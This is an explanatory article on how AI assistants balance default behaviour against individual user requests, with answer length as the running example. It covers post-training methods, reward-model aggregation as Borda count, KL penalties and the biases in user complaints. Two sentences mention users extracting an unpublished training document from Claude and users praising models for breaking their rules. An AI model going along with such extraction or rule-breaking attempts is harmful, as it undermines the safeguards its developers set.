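# Individual User Requests and Population Defaults in AI Assistants

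## Defaults, requests and how an assistant is trained

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models (programs that generate text) that their developers have trained to answer questions and follow instructions. One model serves many people, who do not all want the same thing from it. Suppose two users ask why bread dough has to rest before baking, and both get the same 250-word answer. One then asks for more detail, and the other asks for a shorter answer. The developer could respond to many such replies by training the model to write longer or shorter answers for everyone. It could also leave the usual length alone and make the model better at giving each person the length they ask for.

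The 250-word answer is the assistant's *default*, which is what it does when nothing in the context indicates what this user wants. "Can you make that longer?" is a *local request*, an instruction or complaint from one user about one answer, task or conversation. If the model then writes 500 words for that user but still writes 250 for the next person who asks about dough, this is *conditional adaptation*, in which behaviour changes with evidence about the user or situation while the default stays the same.

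A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question and draws one, so two people who type the same words may get slightly different replies. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a policy. The default is the policy with only the question as input, written p(answer | question), where the bar means "given". Adaptation is p(answer | question, context), where the context is whatever else the model receives, such as an instruction, a note about the user or the earlier messages. For example, the same network might give an answer of over 400 words a probability of 5% when it receives the dough question alone and 90% when the user adds "in detail, please".

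Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, make the same distinction. They measure default behaviour with neutrally worded prompts that specify no perspective and carry no history. They separately measure how well the model changes its behaviour when the prompt calls for it, which they call in-context steerability. In their example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Neither property implies the other. Two models might both write 250 words by default, and their default answers would not show that one can write 50 or 900 on request while the other always writes 250.

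Assistants need defaults because people often don't say what they want. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for some code and gives no other guidance. The assistant could explain the code at length or just deliver something that runs. OpenAI argues that working out the right choice each time would be impractical and would make the model less predictable, so it writes down a starting point that people can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this starting point the assistant's "best guess".

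According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company's revision of 29 October 2026 retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style adapts to what people prefer. The assistant still has a default without a written rule about it, because an answer to someone who has expressed no preference must have some length.

### Where a change can go

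The most far-reaching place to set a default is the model's *weights*, the numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3, a model from 2020) that determine how it turns input text into output. Training changes the weights for every user, and it can store a lot of material in them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, is a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. Before Anthropic published it, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a document of this kind that was not in its instructions, as Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The published version is over 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

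A *system prompt* is text that a developer or product places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. (OpenAI uses "system message" only for text from OpenAI itself and calls what app makers write a "developer message". "System prompt" covers both.) A company with a phone app might write "answer in under 80 words" in its system prompt, and the instruction would apply to everyone who uses the app and nobody else. Users typically don't see this text. A system prompt is hard to classify as either a default or an adaptation, because the model receives it as context but it contains no information about any particular user. In this example, the app's default becomes 80 words, while the model's default is still 250.

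*Stored user information* carries over between a user's conversations. It includes custom instructions, which the user writes once, and memory, which the product builds up from past chats. OpenAI treats both as features of the product around the model. The product typically adds the stored text to the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. The risk is that the assistant treats a request about one task as a general rule. Someone who wanted a short answer about dough may not want one about a mortgage. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on the October revision, OpenAI's models should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says that it is one. An inferred preference must also never override an explicit instruction from the same level of authority or a higher one. These are targets, and OpenAI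 acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet them.

Most local requests appear in the conversation itself and end there. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same source, but the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant. "Keep it short" should therefore carry over to the follow-up question and lapse when the user writes "now explain it properly". If a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. A request for brevity from the start of the chat may then disappear without the user knowing.

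Instructions from these places can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Its own firm rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The user who wants 500 words from the 80-word app will normally lose. Guidelines rank last, and these defaults are so weak that even an implied request can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI put tone and style at this lowest level and put truthfulness and objectivity one level up, where only an explicit instruction can change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged in October. Length is thus about the easiest thing for a user to change, which makes it a convenient example but one that in some respects makes assistants look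 more responsive to users than they are.

### How training sets the default

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant. Given a question about dough, it may well continue with three more questions about dough, since many web pages look like that. *Post-training* then turns this text predictor into an assistant and gives it most of its default manner. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and detailed account of how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 to produce a set of models named InstructGPT.

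OpenAI started with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), using about 13,000 prompts. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. If the people writing the examples tend to explain things in 250 words, the model will tend to as well, whether or not anyone chose that length.

Writing good answers is slow and judging them is easier, so the next stage used *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. To collect more comparisons per sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

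Those choices train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Its scores then guide the assistant's training. The gap between two answers' scores represents how often people would prefer one to the other. With the usual formula, a gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of one point means people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. So if a 250-word explanation beats a 600-word one in 73% of comparisons, it should score about one point higher. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, but no information about who was judging.

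*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) consists of collecting the comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the assistant against it. In the last step, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. If the reward model scores the 250-word explanation above the 600-word one, the assistant will write fewer long explanations.

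Unchecked, this process goes too far, because the reward model only approximates what people like and is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. If it slightly overrates bullet points, an assistant trained hard enough against it may end up writing nothing else. To prevent this, developers add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the assistant's answer probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a starting model that writes short and long answers equally often, the divergence is 0.02 after a move to 60% short answers and 0.37 after a move to 90%. A small shift is therefore barely penalized, while a large one must raise the reward enough to offset the penalty. The developer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty.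 *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the assistant does not end up giving a single high-scoring answer.

The same paper introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If people preferred a 100-word answer to a 400-word one, DPO raises the probability of the first relative to the second, compared with the starting model. It has the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as RLHF or better, with a much simpler training process.

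An assistant's behavior depends partly on who judges its training examples. InstructGPT was trained on the judgments of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and given detailed instructions, and who had to guess from the text of a prompt what its writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, not of humanity at large. Any two contractors made the same choice 72.6% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in taste.

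The details of commercial training have surely changed since 2022, but the basic methods are still in use. Dierking and colleagues, writing in October 2026, chose SFT, RLHF and DPO for their experiments because these methods are widely used. OpenAI deliberately keeps its exact recipes out of the Model Spec, though it says that different aspects of behaviour often need different techniques.

Each of these methods can train a model's responses to specific requests as well as its defaults. The prompt in a training example can be a bare question, a question with an instruction attached, or a whole conversation. Rewarding a 250-word answer to a bare question acts on p(answer | question), while rewarding a 50-word answer to the same question followed by "keep it brief" acts on p(answer | question, context). InstructGPT's training data contained many kinds of instructions, and its contractors judged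 the finished model better than GPT-3 at keeping to explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less". A single round of post-training had changed the model's defaults and made it more responsive to requests about length.

### What should change

When two users make conflicting requests about the same kind of answer, should the developer change p(answer | question), change p(answer | question, context), or leave both as they are?

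The first two options are compatible. A developer might conclude that 250 words is too long for most people who ask about dough, and train the model in the same update to default to 150 words and to expand properly when someone wants more. A better default helps people who never say what they want, and better adaptation helps those whom any single default would not suit.

In practice, training can also improve a model's ability to follow requests while leaving its default largely unchanged, as one of the experiments by Dierking and colleagues demonstrates. The researchers had trained Llama-3.1, an openly available model from Meta, towards one side of several cultural disagreements, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. It then took that side by default and almost never managed to answer from both sides when instructed to. They gave it a little extra training on a narrower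 task, picking which of two answers matched a described view. Its success at following either side on request rose from near zero to over 90% on questions it had not trained on, and its default largely stayed the same. The researchers point out that some of that gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The questions were also multiple-choice and about values, so the result shows that a developer can repair adaptation without giving up a trained default, but not that the same fix would work for answer length.

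## What a request for longer or shorter answers is evidence of

When a user responds to a 250-word answer about bread dough with "Can you make that shorter?", the request is good evidence that one person wanted fewer than 250 words on one occasion. It doesn't show how many fewer, and it may not even be about length, since someone who found the paragraph on gluten confusing might type the same thing. A developer who wants to do more than rewrite that one answer has to decide how far to generalize from the request.

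### Four readings of "shorter"

A request for a longer or shorter answer could apply to the current answer, to that kind of task, to everything the user asks, or to all users. The request alone is enough evidence for the assistant to change the current answer, and if that is a mistake, the user only has to send one more message. The assistant needs separate evidence for each wider interpretation.

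When extending a request to a kind of task, it helps to know where such requests stop as well as where they recur. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied what happens without that knowledge, and give the example of a user who wants concise work emails but detailed personal ones. For each piece of feedback, they collected prompts where it applied, unrelated prompts, and prompts that only looked related. For the feedback "answer Python coding questions with code only", a request for a queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular only appears to be. With existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed elsewhere. Their method trained the new behaviour on the first group of prompts and the old behaviour on the other two, which reduced this overgeneralisation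 by 30%.

If a request for longer or shorter answers reflects a lasting preference, it should predict what the same person likes in later conversations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Longer answers generally scored higher, by about 5.6 points for each standard deviation of extra length. This bonus was smaller for people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, by an estimated 3.5 points for someone who had asked every time. Requests therefore do help predict later preferences, but a single request is weak evidence. Requests had no detectable link to the weight people gave to length in the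 conversation they were commenting on.

Treating one user's request as evidence of what all users want requires evidence about people who never made the request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took negative feedback from real chats and had a language model judge whether each piece should apply to all future users who ask the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the verdicts and agreed with 86% of them. In one example of feedback that should not apply to everyone, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Nobody asked the other users, so the verdicts are judgments about what they would want. They are probably most reliable for plain errors, because a wrong date is wrong for everybody, and least reliable for matters of taste like length.

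*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in the PRISM survey wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Respondents often distinguished what it should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". Most of the values the researchers coded for each appeared in fewer than a quarter of responses, and even truthfulness appeared in only 49%. The coding left out specific requests for brevity, so there is no figure for length, but the general pattern is a reason to doubt that everyone shares one person's wish.

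### An invented example

How much can a better default achieve? The numbers here are made up. Half of an assistant's users want 100-word answers and half want 400, whatever they ask about. Suppose that the cost of getting the length wrong is the square of the error in words, so that missing by 200 words is four times as bad as missing by 100. For any default length *d*, the average cost is then

average cost = variance of what people want + (average of what people want − *d*)²

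Users want 250 words on average, so a default of 250 makes the second term zero. Every user still gets an answer 150 words too long or too short, so the first term is 150² = 22,500, and no default can reduce it.

All 22,500 is *between-user variance*, the part of the variance that comes from differences between users' preferences. If each person's preference also varied from task to task, with a standard deviation of 50 words, the total variance would rise to 25,000. Knowing exactly who was asking would remove 22,500 of that. The other 2,500 would remain until the assistant also knew something about the task.

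Suppose again that users have fixed wishes, for either 100 or 400 words, and that the assistant has a signal of which length a user wants, such as a remark earlier in the chat, that is right 90% of the time. If the assistant follows the signal outright, one answer in ten will be 300 words off, for an average squared error of 0.1 × 300² = 9,000. It could instead hedge by writing the average length wanted by users with that signal. This is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130 words when the signal points to a short answer, and 370 words when it points to a long one. Hedging lowers the average squared error to 0.9 × 30² + 0.1 × 270² = 8,100.

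Following a poor signal outright can be worse than ignoring it. With accuracy *q*, following it outright gives an average squared error of (1 − *q*) × 90,000, which is below the 22,500 from giving everyone 250 words only when *q* is above 75%. At 60% accuracy, following outright gives an error of 36,000 and hedging gives 21,600, so hedging is still slightly better than giving everyone 250 words.

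Some of these results depend on squaring the error. If an answer that is 200 words off is only twice as bad as one that is 100 words off, the absolute error is the right measure, and the comparison changes.

| What the assistant writes (half want 100 words, half want 400) | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words for everyone | 22,500 | 150 |
| 130 or 370 words, on a signal that is 90% accurate | 8,100 | 54 |
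| 100 or 400 words, on the same signal | 9,000 | 30 |
| Exactly what each user wants | 0 | 0 |

Under absolute error, every default from 100 to 400 words gives the same average error, 150 words, because each word added to the default brings half the users one word closer to the length they want and takes the other half one word further away. Following the signal outright is now better than hedging, and it beats the default whenever the signal is more than 50% accurate. It is also plausible that people are content with anything within 50 words of what they wanted and annoyed otherwise. In that case, the 250-word compromise annoys everyone, while a default of 100 or 400 satisfies half.

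An even split is the best case for adaptation. If instead 80% of users want 400 words and 20% want 100, the average preference is 340, and moving the default there from 250 cuts the mean squared error from 22,500 to 14,400. Under absolute error, the best default is 400, which cuts the mean error from 150 words to 60. In this population the default was too short, and the developer should lengthen it. But the minority's answers would go from 150 words too long to 240 or 300 too long, depending on which default is chosen.

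Adaptation can still remove much of the remaining error. With the same 90% signal and an 80–20 split, the best hedged answers are about 192 and 392 words, and the squared error drops to roughly 6,700. The shorter answer is well above 100 words because long-answer users are so common that only 69% of the people the signal marks as wanting short answers actually want them.

Individual requests also complicate the choice of the 80%. If everyone who likes short answers reliably asks for them and the assistant complies, the default only has to suit the people who make no request. Those people may want something different from users as a whole, and developers have the least information about them.

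### Who complains

Complaints are a biased sample of opinion. Of 10,000 users from the same invented population, half find the default of 250 words too long and half find it too short. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second complain, the developer receives 500 complaints about long answers and 100 about short ones, a ratio of five to one even though opinion is evenly split.

With those complaint rates, the smaller group can even send more requests. If 8,000 users want longer answers and 2,000 want shorter ones, the developer receives 160 requests for longer answers and 200 for shorter ones. A developer that trusted the count would shorten answers that four-fifths of users found too short. Dividing each count by its complaint rate would recover the true numbers, but the developer can't learn the rates from the complaints alone. To estimate them, it would have to ask a random sample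 of users, including some who never complain.

People who find answers too long could easily complain at a different rate from people who find them too short. A person can skim an overlong answer and leave, or respond to a short one with a follow-up question that may not look like a complaint. It's hard to say in advance which group would complain more.

Complaints also depend on the current default. If the developer in the example cut the default to 100 words, nobody would complain about long answers, since half the users would get exactly what they want and the other half would want more. With a default of 400 words, the only complaints would be that answers are too long. A developer that responded to each round of complaints could keep switching between the two defaults, with new complaints seeming to justify each change.

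In PRISM, for example, Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of participants and at least one for a shorter answer from 7%. But the median answer in the dataset was 57 words long, and a length cap cut off about 13% of answers in mid-sentence. The same people might well have reversed the ratio if they had received the much longer answers that assistants often give now. PRISM does reduce the other bias, because it collected written comments on each conversation instead of waiting for people to volunteer them. Even so, the true shares are probably higher, because the researchers' rules for finding requests caught only about a fifth of those that a human coder recognised.

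In ordinary chats, user feedback is mostly negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of the 34 from WildChat. Praise was rare, and negative feedback was common in later turns. But their definition is broad enough to include rephrasing a question and asking for missing detail, so "tell me more about the gluten" can count as negative feedback. Users who were happy with the first reply may also have left, in which case the later turns over-represent those who were not.

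Praise is also an unreliable guide. In the LMSYS logs, prompts whose answers users praised were of lower quality than randomly chosen prompts. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and encouraged it when it complied.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of training on complaints about individual answers. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite 20,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback, once with the complaint in view and once from scratch, and trained two small models on the results. If a user had asked for more detail after the first answer, the training example paired the original question with a more detailed answer. This makes one user's request part of the default for everyone, which requires evidence that other users want the same thing. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised one model's score on a set of 80 short, hand-written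 questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on harder questions from real users from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. They also note that some people like detailed explanations and others short answers, and they leave open whose preferences a model should follow.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They kept only the feedback that their test classed as applying to all users, then had two models revise the criticised answers with and without it. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model 53% and 26%. An automated judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases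 for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A poor score from an automated judge is therefore less convincing as evidence against feedback. However, the researchers only revised individual answers and did not train a model, and on real chats human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed. The two studies are also partly compatible, because feedback may help a good deal once someone has removed the half that applies to a single user.

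### When the default is at fault

Some complaints about length reveal a problem that affects nearly everyone. The clearest evidence comes from questions that need only a short answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 such prompts. They fall into three categories: unclear messages such as a row of emoji, questions with a single short factual answer, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. A model's YapScore on a prompt is how many characters longer its answer is than theirs. Its YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

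The researchers tested 76 models, released up to late 2025, with no system prompt, so the results describe defaults. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex, at 23 extra characters, while GPT-5.2 scored 87. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also described its size. The researchers also report a mild upward trend in wordiness, with a correlation of 0.21 between release date and YapIndex among 57 models. That is too weak to rely on, since a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance more than one time in ten.

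An obvious limit of the benchmark is that it never counts an answer as too short. Its creators settled the ideal answers among themselves and did not test whether users prefer "Jupiter" alone or with a sentence about its size. I expect opinions to vary on the planet question. It's harder to imagine many users wanting several paragraphs for a row of emoji or a one-line command.

The category scores also show why making answers shorter for every user need not mean making them shorter for every task. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 1.5 characters to its one-line code and 153.5 to its factual answers. Shortening everything the model writes would not improve its code, which has nothing left to cut, and might damage explanations that were already the right length. A developer can change the default for one kind of question without changing it for the others.

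Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, examined what the extra text consists of. They gave 12 models, most of them now old, questions from five datasets that came with reference answers. On questions from Bing searches, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 128. The researchers also labelled the text of 500 answers from ten models. The core answer made up about 42% of the text. Another 21% was helpful additional information and 11.5% was explanation, while 18% had nothing to do with the question and 5% was pleasantries.

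Those categories come close to separating a faulty default from a difference in taste. Hardly anyone wants the irrelevant 18%, much of which came from a few model families, especially Phi-3. A developer can therefore remove it for all users, and a complaint about it is worth generalising. Some users ask for the additional information and the explanations, while others ask for answers without them. A beginner may want more of them than a reader who already bakes, who may want none. A complaint that an answer is too long could be about either kind of text, so it makes sense to look at the answer before counting the complaint.

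### The argument for adaptation

Removing text that nobody wants still leaves a choice about the rest. The case for adapting to each user there, in preference to moving the default, depends on four premises:

1. Users differ in lasting ways.
2. The developer or the model can detect the differences.
3. The model can act on them.
4. Acting on them is good for the user and for other people.

The first would be false if one person's wishes varied as much between days or tasks as they do from other people's. Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on this for length. They estimated how much weight each PRISM participant gave to greater length when rating answers. The weights averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers on balance, and the rest preferred longer ones to varying degrees. Length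 showed the largest stable differences between people of the twelve features studied, but for most of the features, the weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people. A second method, which made fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm that people differ stably in the weight they give to length.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether preferences between particular answers last. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had originally found one answer much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had found it slightly better. Ten people are too few to establish much, but mild preferences could plausibly be the least stable, and many complaints about length are presumably mild. If the first premise failed, the assistant should adapt to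 the task rather than to the user.

The second premise would fail if information about a person never improved on a good guess about people in general. At present, the improvement is very small. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated that person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. A model with no information about the individual correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time. The most useful personal information raised that accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11.

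Simulations in the same study suggest that this result is to be expected from about six conversations even when the differences are real, so it reflects sparse data and doesn't refute the premise. The personal information that helped most was what people had written about wanting longer or shorter answers. A single sentence such as "always keep it under 100 words" provides information that a handful of ratings could not. In the invented example's terms, the request may be a 90% signal, while the ratings are barely better than a coin toss.

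The third premise would be false if a model that had the right information still wrote the same answers, or applied that information in the wrong places. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models talk over ten sessions with simulated users whose preferences included answer length. The simulated users scored the replies on seven qualities, including whether the length suited them. Most models improved little or not at all from session to session. However, the reported trend combines all seven qualities, and simulated users may be easier or harder to please than people. Apparent adaptation can also be a general shift. In *PRISM-X* (2026), personalised fine-tuning made answers about 297 characters longer on average.

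More recent models have the opposite problem of applying stored preferences too often. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a stored preference and a request, and varied only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case and not in the other. In one example, the stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else, and the user wants advice on ordering at a counter in a market. When the user's wristband had only enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. Across the benchmark, models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and gave two suitable answers in only 3.6% to 18.3%. The preferences concerned things like food, films and gifts, and another language model did the scoring,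 so the figures may not apply to length. But an assistant would make the same mistake if it applied a request for brevity about dough to a question about mortgages. Until models do better at this, an instruction with a stated scope is safer than a stored preference without one.

The fourth premise, that people should get what they ask for, fails for the users who praised a model for breaking its rules, since serving them better could harm others. Requests about length seldom raise this problem as sharply, but a short answer about a medicine can leave out an important warning, and long answers use more energy. Poddar and colleagues cut energy use by 25% to 60% with prompts that asked for shorter or more focused answers. They argue on those grounds that models should give minimal answers by default, even though some users would enjoy the extra material. This argument for changing the default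 doesn't depend on what most users want.

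## How pooled feedback selects one answer for everyone

A developer that gives everyone the same default has to combine conflicting preferences, and standard post-training does this without anyone choosing a rule for it. The developer collects comparisons from many people and merges them without recording who made which. In this *pooled feedback*, a 60–40 split in favour of long answers looks the same whether it comes from two groups with firm, opposite preferences or from many people who were each nearly indifferent.

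The reward model turns such splits into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind the earlier figure of 73% for a one-point gap. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With only two answers, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer a long answer about bread dough to a short one, the long answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. The formula describes a single person who chooses somewhat at random. When it is fitted to a divided population, that person is what Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In this example, the mythical user mildly prefers long answers and may resemble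 nobody in the data.

### An election among answers

With three or more answers, a single set of scores often can't reproduce every split. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how reward models score answers when raters' choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but never reaches the model, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that if raters compare all pairs equally often and the data are unlimited, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. In an election, the equivalent rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

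The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Here it is with answer lengths in place of colours:

| Answer | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3, 4 and 5 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3rd choice | 1st choice | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Medium | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
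| Long | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 2 × 1 = 2 |

Three of the five voters like the short answer best, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes ranks the medium one first. It puts medium 0.31 points above short, which implies that medium should win 58% of their direct comparisons, but medium actually wins 40%. The model gets this pair wrong because the same scores also have to fit medium's unanimous win over long.

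If the developer had left out the long answer, short would have beaten medium by three votes to two. The choice of candidates can therefore decide the default, even when the extra candidate has no chance of winning. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who want short answers falsely ranked long second, short would win with 6 points, against 5 for long and 4 for medium.

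The theorem's conditions matter because real datasets don't cover all pairs equally. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. However, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports violations of majority preference even with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. Borda count is probably best treated as a guide to what pooling tends to do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues more generally that a training objective can commit a developer to a voting rule even when the developer meant to stay neutral.

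### When the compromise wins

Medium won in the table because two raters ranked it first and the other three ranked it second. A compromise that no rater ranks first usually loses. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers long, medium, short, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Long then wins with an average of 1.2 points per rater, against 1.0 for medium and 0.8 for short, even though 40% of raters ranked it last.

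That can be a bad result for users as a whole. If people value their favourite at 1, the medium answer at 0.9 and their last choice at 0, the average value is 0.6 for the long answer and 0.9 for the medium one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a similar example in which the "voters" are different questions that a model can't tell apart. So a single person whose wishes vary from task to task can cause the same problem as a divided population.

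Those raters always choose the answer they like better. If they choose with some randomness, weak preferences produce splits closer to even, so the pooled data contain some information about how much people care. Suppose the earlier population, evenly split between preferring 100 and 400 words, has dissatisfaction that grows with the square of the distance from the ideal length. If people choose their ideal length over 250 words 73% of the time, the same degree of randomness means they choose 250 words over the opposite extreme 95% of the time, because the opposite extreme is twice as far from their ideal and so four times as dissatisfying. The 250-word answer then wins 61% of comparisons with each extreme, and the reward model scores it highest. If dissatisfaction is instead proportional to the distance, both figures are 73% and all three lengths tie.

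Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the reward model ranks answers by their average value to users if disagreement has the same distribution for every answer. The model can fail badly when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so most users have a little less to read, but some students miss information they need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because it would give a group with extreme preferences more influence over the result.

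### From a small lead to near certainty

The scores determine which answer training favours. The last stage of training determines how strongly. Given the KL penalty, which holds the assistant near the base model (the model before this stage), the best possible solution has an exact formula:

trained probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how strongly training changes the model, so a larger β means a weaker KL penalty. Dierking and colleagues define β this way, but many papers use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.

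When we compare two answers, Z cancels out, and the final odds are the base odds multiplied by e^(β × reward gap). Suppose the base model writes long and short answers equally often and raters prefer the long one 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln 1.5, so the final odds of a long answer are 1.5 to the power β. At β = 1, the assistant writes long answers 60% of the time. At β = 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, so 98% of answers are long.

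| Raters who prefer long answers | Long answers at β = 1 | At β = 10 | At β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Moving from 50% to 98% long answers raises the average reward by 0.20, and at β = 10 the penalty for the move is only 0.06. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests reading the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the base model supplies the prior odds and the reward acts as evidence. At β = 10, training in effect counts the same 60–40 vote as ten independent pieces of evidence.

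An exact 50–50 split does not change the default. Both answers have the same reward, so changing how often the assistant writes each one incurs a penalty without raising the reward. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is zero. If the base model wrote short answers 90% of the time, the trained model will too, at any β. Thousands of people may want something else, but their preferences cancel out. In practice, the split is rarely exact. If 1,000 people drawn from an evenly divided population each make one comparison, the result will be at least as lopsided as 52–48 about one time in five. At β = 10, a 52–48 result makes 69% of answers the same length.

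When the base model already favors one kind of answer, the result depends on that tendency as well as on the raters' preferences. If the base model writes long answers 20% of the time and raters prefer them 60–40, long answers make up 27% of the total at β = 1 and about 94% at β = 10. Until β exceeds 3.4, users get short answers more often than long ones, even though most raters prefer long ones.

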